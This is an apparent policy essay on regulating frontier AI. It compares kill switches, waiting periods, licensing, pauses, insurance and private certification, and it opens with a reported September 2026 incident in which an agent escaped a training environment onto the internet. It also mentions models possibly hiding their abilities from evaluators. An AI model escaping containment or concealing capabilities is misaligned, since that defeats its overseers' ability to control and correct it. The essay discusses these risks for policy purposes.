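Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had got onto the internet from a training environment. The company now has a central stop system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also cuts off output if the system itself fails.

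The improvement is smaller than the difference between those two figures. The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the job, while the two and a half hours also included the time taken to notice the problem and decide. OpenAI gives staff up to 30 minutes to show that a severe alarm is false, so an agent could still run for half an hour. In June, staff saw the alarm and advised that the run could continue, so a faster switch would not have helped.

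A useful test would therefore begin with an unannounced alarm and measure how long the agents take to stop. It would also show whether the person in charge knew the decision was theirs. Making sure they know is the reason for naming an owner, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose in "Who Can Say No?".

The owner also needs evidence to base the decision on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November it had extended its safeguards across research, use by staff and public release, the three stages set out in its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

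Stopping a run by mistake wastes expensive computing time, and monitoring for problems also costs money. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it uses during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A law that required a small developer with harmless models to do the same would waste the developer's money.

None of the three laws plainly requires a tested stop. SB 53 comes closest, because a developer that promises one in its safety framework has to keep the promise. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Bills that would require kill switches are pending in Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

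### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is harder to introduce before responsibility is settled. Someone has to decide whether the developer or the customer buys the cover, and a liability policy pays only when the law holds the policyholder liable. Legislators could avoid the second problem by requiring cover that pays victims regardless of fault, as workers' compensation does, but they would still have to choose who pays the premiums.

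We would also learn slowly from the scheme, because there are so few developers. Ending it would be inconvenient but possible once companies have signed contracts and passed the cost on to customers. The scheme can be adopted at any time until a company causes a loss it can't pay for, but nobody can predict when that will happen.

No state or EU law described here requires insurance, and it is not among Amodei's five principles. A modest requirement to insure against ordinary losses, such as the cost of repairing another company's network, seems reasonable once legislators have decided who should buy the insurance, but it would do little about a catastrophe.

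### Amodei's plan

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The second essay, at the end of November, outlined a law with five parts. Amodei's own essay and Parekh's summary describe them as follows:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
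- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

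Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Amodei doesn't want the plan to replace other law. Federal rules would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied could still be sued, and would pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So the plan leaves the question of who pays to ordinary negligence law, with all its gaps, and none of the plan's five parts depends on the answer.

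Hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that the essay proposes no government role, waiting period or enforcement. OpenAI has said elsewhere that it wants mandatory national safety rules, so the two companies may disagree more about what a law should contain than about whether to have one.

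### How a waiting period works

Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

The waiting period is meant to address the worry that a better model speeds up AI research, which produces a still better model, and so on until people can't keep up. If each model could be built only with the help of the one before, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. In practice, researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the effect would be weaker.

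Waiting would mostly hurt frontier developers and anyone who would have benefited from the next model sooner. The main objection is that a company or country that didn't wait could overtake those that did. Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator would have to know which model helped with which experiment. Dean and Larsen think their logs could be used for this, which is another reason to require logs first.

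A government can easily end a waiting period, but it can't recover the time spent waiting. The wait produces knowledge only if somebody uses it to test the new model. The chance to adopt a waiting period may pass quite soon, because a rule meant to keep AI research from accelerating out of control is of little use once that has happened.

Reporting and similar measures might not be enough by themselves. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with Anthropic's proposals, Amodei argues that early AI policies were meant to gather information and keep options open, and that AI has since advanced too far for that to suffice. The four questions favour mild measures, so they could lead a cautious legislator to document a disaster without preventing it. A limited waiting period seems a sensible next step for the few companies at the frontier, provided that the law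 also requires tests during the wait.

### Licensing

A licensing law would forbid companies from training or releasing certain models without government approval. Parekh thinks Amodei's plan comes close to this, because an agency could stop a training run even when there was no immediate danger. He calls it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

If a company needs a licence, every delay at the agency holds up its work. If the agency instead has the power to block a particular training run, the company can go ahead unless the agency acts. A power to block runs is easier to undo than licensing and needs fewer staff, but a dangerous run could begin before anyone at the agency noticed.

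Both make sense whoever is responsible for past harm. But an agency would have to know which safeguards are good enough, and regulators may not know this yet. A full licensing system could also be hard to remove once officials and licensed companies depend on it. On the other hand, it will be much harder to set up if hundreds of companies can train dangerous models.

The better choice for now is probably a power to block particular runs, with published grounds, a time limit and a right of appeal. Amodei also wants a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The American government has already used export law to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, so such a procedure might restrain officials as well as companies. General licensing can wait until evaluators know enough to write the conditions.

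### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic is asking for rules that would protect it from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In October Sacks had conceded that some ideas in an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.).

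In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Other sceptics saw the call as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

The charge that the plan protects established companies is much stronger against some parts of it than others. Licensing can keep new companies out, and a large company can better afford to apply. Embedded evaluators would also burden a start-up. But a waiting period mainly holds back whoever has the newest model, which gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic had the joint best public model in November, so a waiting period would be an odd way for it to protect its position. Legislators can deal with much of the problem by limiting the costly duties to the largest developers and having someone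 else write the details.

Sacks has also suggested that no law is needed. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks told Amodei in September to "go ahead", since "you guys are the frontier". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued the same weekend that companies are responsible for making AI safe and that Congress should leave it to them. Johnson may well be right about the companies' responsibility, but that doesn't mean Congress has none. Carmakers are responsible for building safe cars, and Congress still made them recall dangerous ones.

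Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the delay is six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial", and more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Anthropic has also proposed publishing figures on its own automated research. These steps support Sacks's point that a company can act without permission, but they don't show that one company's delay makes everyone safer, since OpenAI and Google have gained six weeks.

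### A general pause

A general pause would temporarily stop all companies from training models stronger than today's. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments and companies agree on a pause, or at least a slowdown, to give society time to adjust (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks that careful companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

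Whether a pause makes sense doesn't depend on who is responsible for AI's harms, so it passes the first question. It does badly on the second. Governments could lift a pause, but people might die in the meantime for lack of a treatment it delayed. Chips would also pile up during the pause, so progress could be unusually fast when it ended. Researchers could use the time to study existing models, but they would learn less about the next ones. A pause that only some countries observed might leave less careful developers in the lead.

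The harm from delay doesn't justify a general pause at present, because waiting periods and a power to block particular runs could prevent some of the same harm with much less disruption. This depends on those measures working. Even with cost-effective precautions, the experts Saeri and colleagues questioned estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably think milder measures are inadequate. The case for a pause would be much stronger if agents kept escaping after developers adopted these measures, or if evaluators found they could no longer tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

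A company can pause its own work for a narrower reason. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a time in September. A law could require any developer to do the same after a serious escape until it finds and fixes the cause.

### Private certification

The main rival to government testing is a plan Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, or none. If a developer met its chosen body's standard of care, which would be higher than the ordinary one, victims could not sue it in tort for what its customers did with its models.

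Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Competing bodies could try different methods, and a developer that disliked all of them could stay under existing law. He would certify companies rather than individual models, because a company's models change almost weekly.

Companies might choose whichever body required the least of them. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the bodies. But the bodies would still depend on attracting companies, much as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

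The protection from lawsuits is a bigger problem, because it settles in advance that the victim or the customer bears the loss. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account and then disappeared, the victim could not sue the developer even if better safeguards would have stopped the fraud. A later government could repeal the protection, but probably could not revive claims already barred. Fewer lawsuits would also mean less evidence about what went wrong.

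The protection would not have covered OpenAI in July, since no customer was misusing anything. Certification might still have helped if the certifier had inspected OpenAI's tests. A government can therefore try competing certifiers now and leave out the protection until it has decided who should pay for misuse. Without the protection, fewer companies would volunteer, so the government would have to make certification compulsory for the largest developers or offer them another incentive, such as fewer government inspections.

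### Which measures fit which position

The answers to the four questions, and the positions that would support each measure, are roughly these:

| Measure | Sensible whoever is responsible? | Can a government undo it? | Useful knowledge? | When the chance passes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | A lot | With each unreported incident | All three positions |
| Developers' logs | Yes | Yes | A lot | With each unrecorded run | All three positions |
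| Shared agent identifiers | Mostly | Less easily over time | Some | As anonymous agents spread | All three in principle, after trials |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | A lot | With each new model | All three positions |
| Named owner and tested stop | Yes | Yes | Some | At the next escape | Mainly governing conduct now |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly | Mostly | Some, slowly | At the first loss too big to pay | Mainly liability law |
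| Waiting period | Yes | Yes, but not the lost time | Only with tests | Once AI research runs by itself | Governing conduct now |
| General licensing | Yes | With difficulty | Some | As training gets cheaper | Governing conduct now, but premature |
| General pause | Yes | Only partly | Some | Uncertain | Not justified by delay alone |
| Certification with protection from lawsuits | No | Not for past victims | Some | No clear deadline | None without settling who pays |

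People who want to settle responsibility before governing AI need facts about what AI systems did, and people who rely on liability need evidence for the courts. Both groups so have a reason to support reports, logs and evaluators, even if they reject every other rule.

Requiring a named owner and a tested way to stop the system is more controversial. People who favor relying on liability could object that companies will adopt both anyway to avoid paying damages, and that a law might lock in a poor method. People who want responsibility settled first could worry that the named owner will get the blame. Legislators can answer both groups by requiring companies to pass a test but letting them choose the method, and by stating in the law that being the named owner is not evidence of fault.

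People who oppose using a technology until somebody can be held responsible for it might support a pause on AI agents. But they could also accept agents with a named owner, if the owner could actually stop them.

California's legislature could start by amending SB 53 so that an agent's escape counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The yearly review of the law's definitions won't make this change, because it covers only which models and developers count as frontier.
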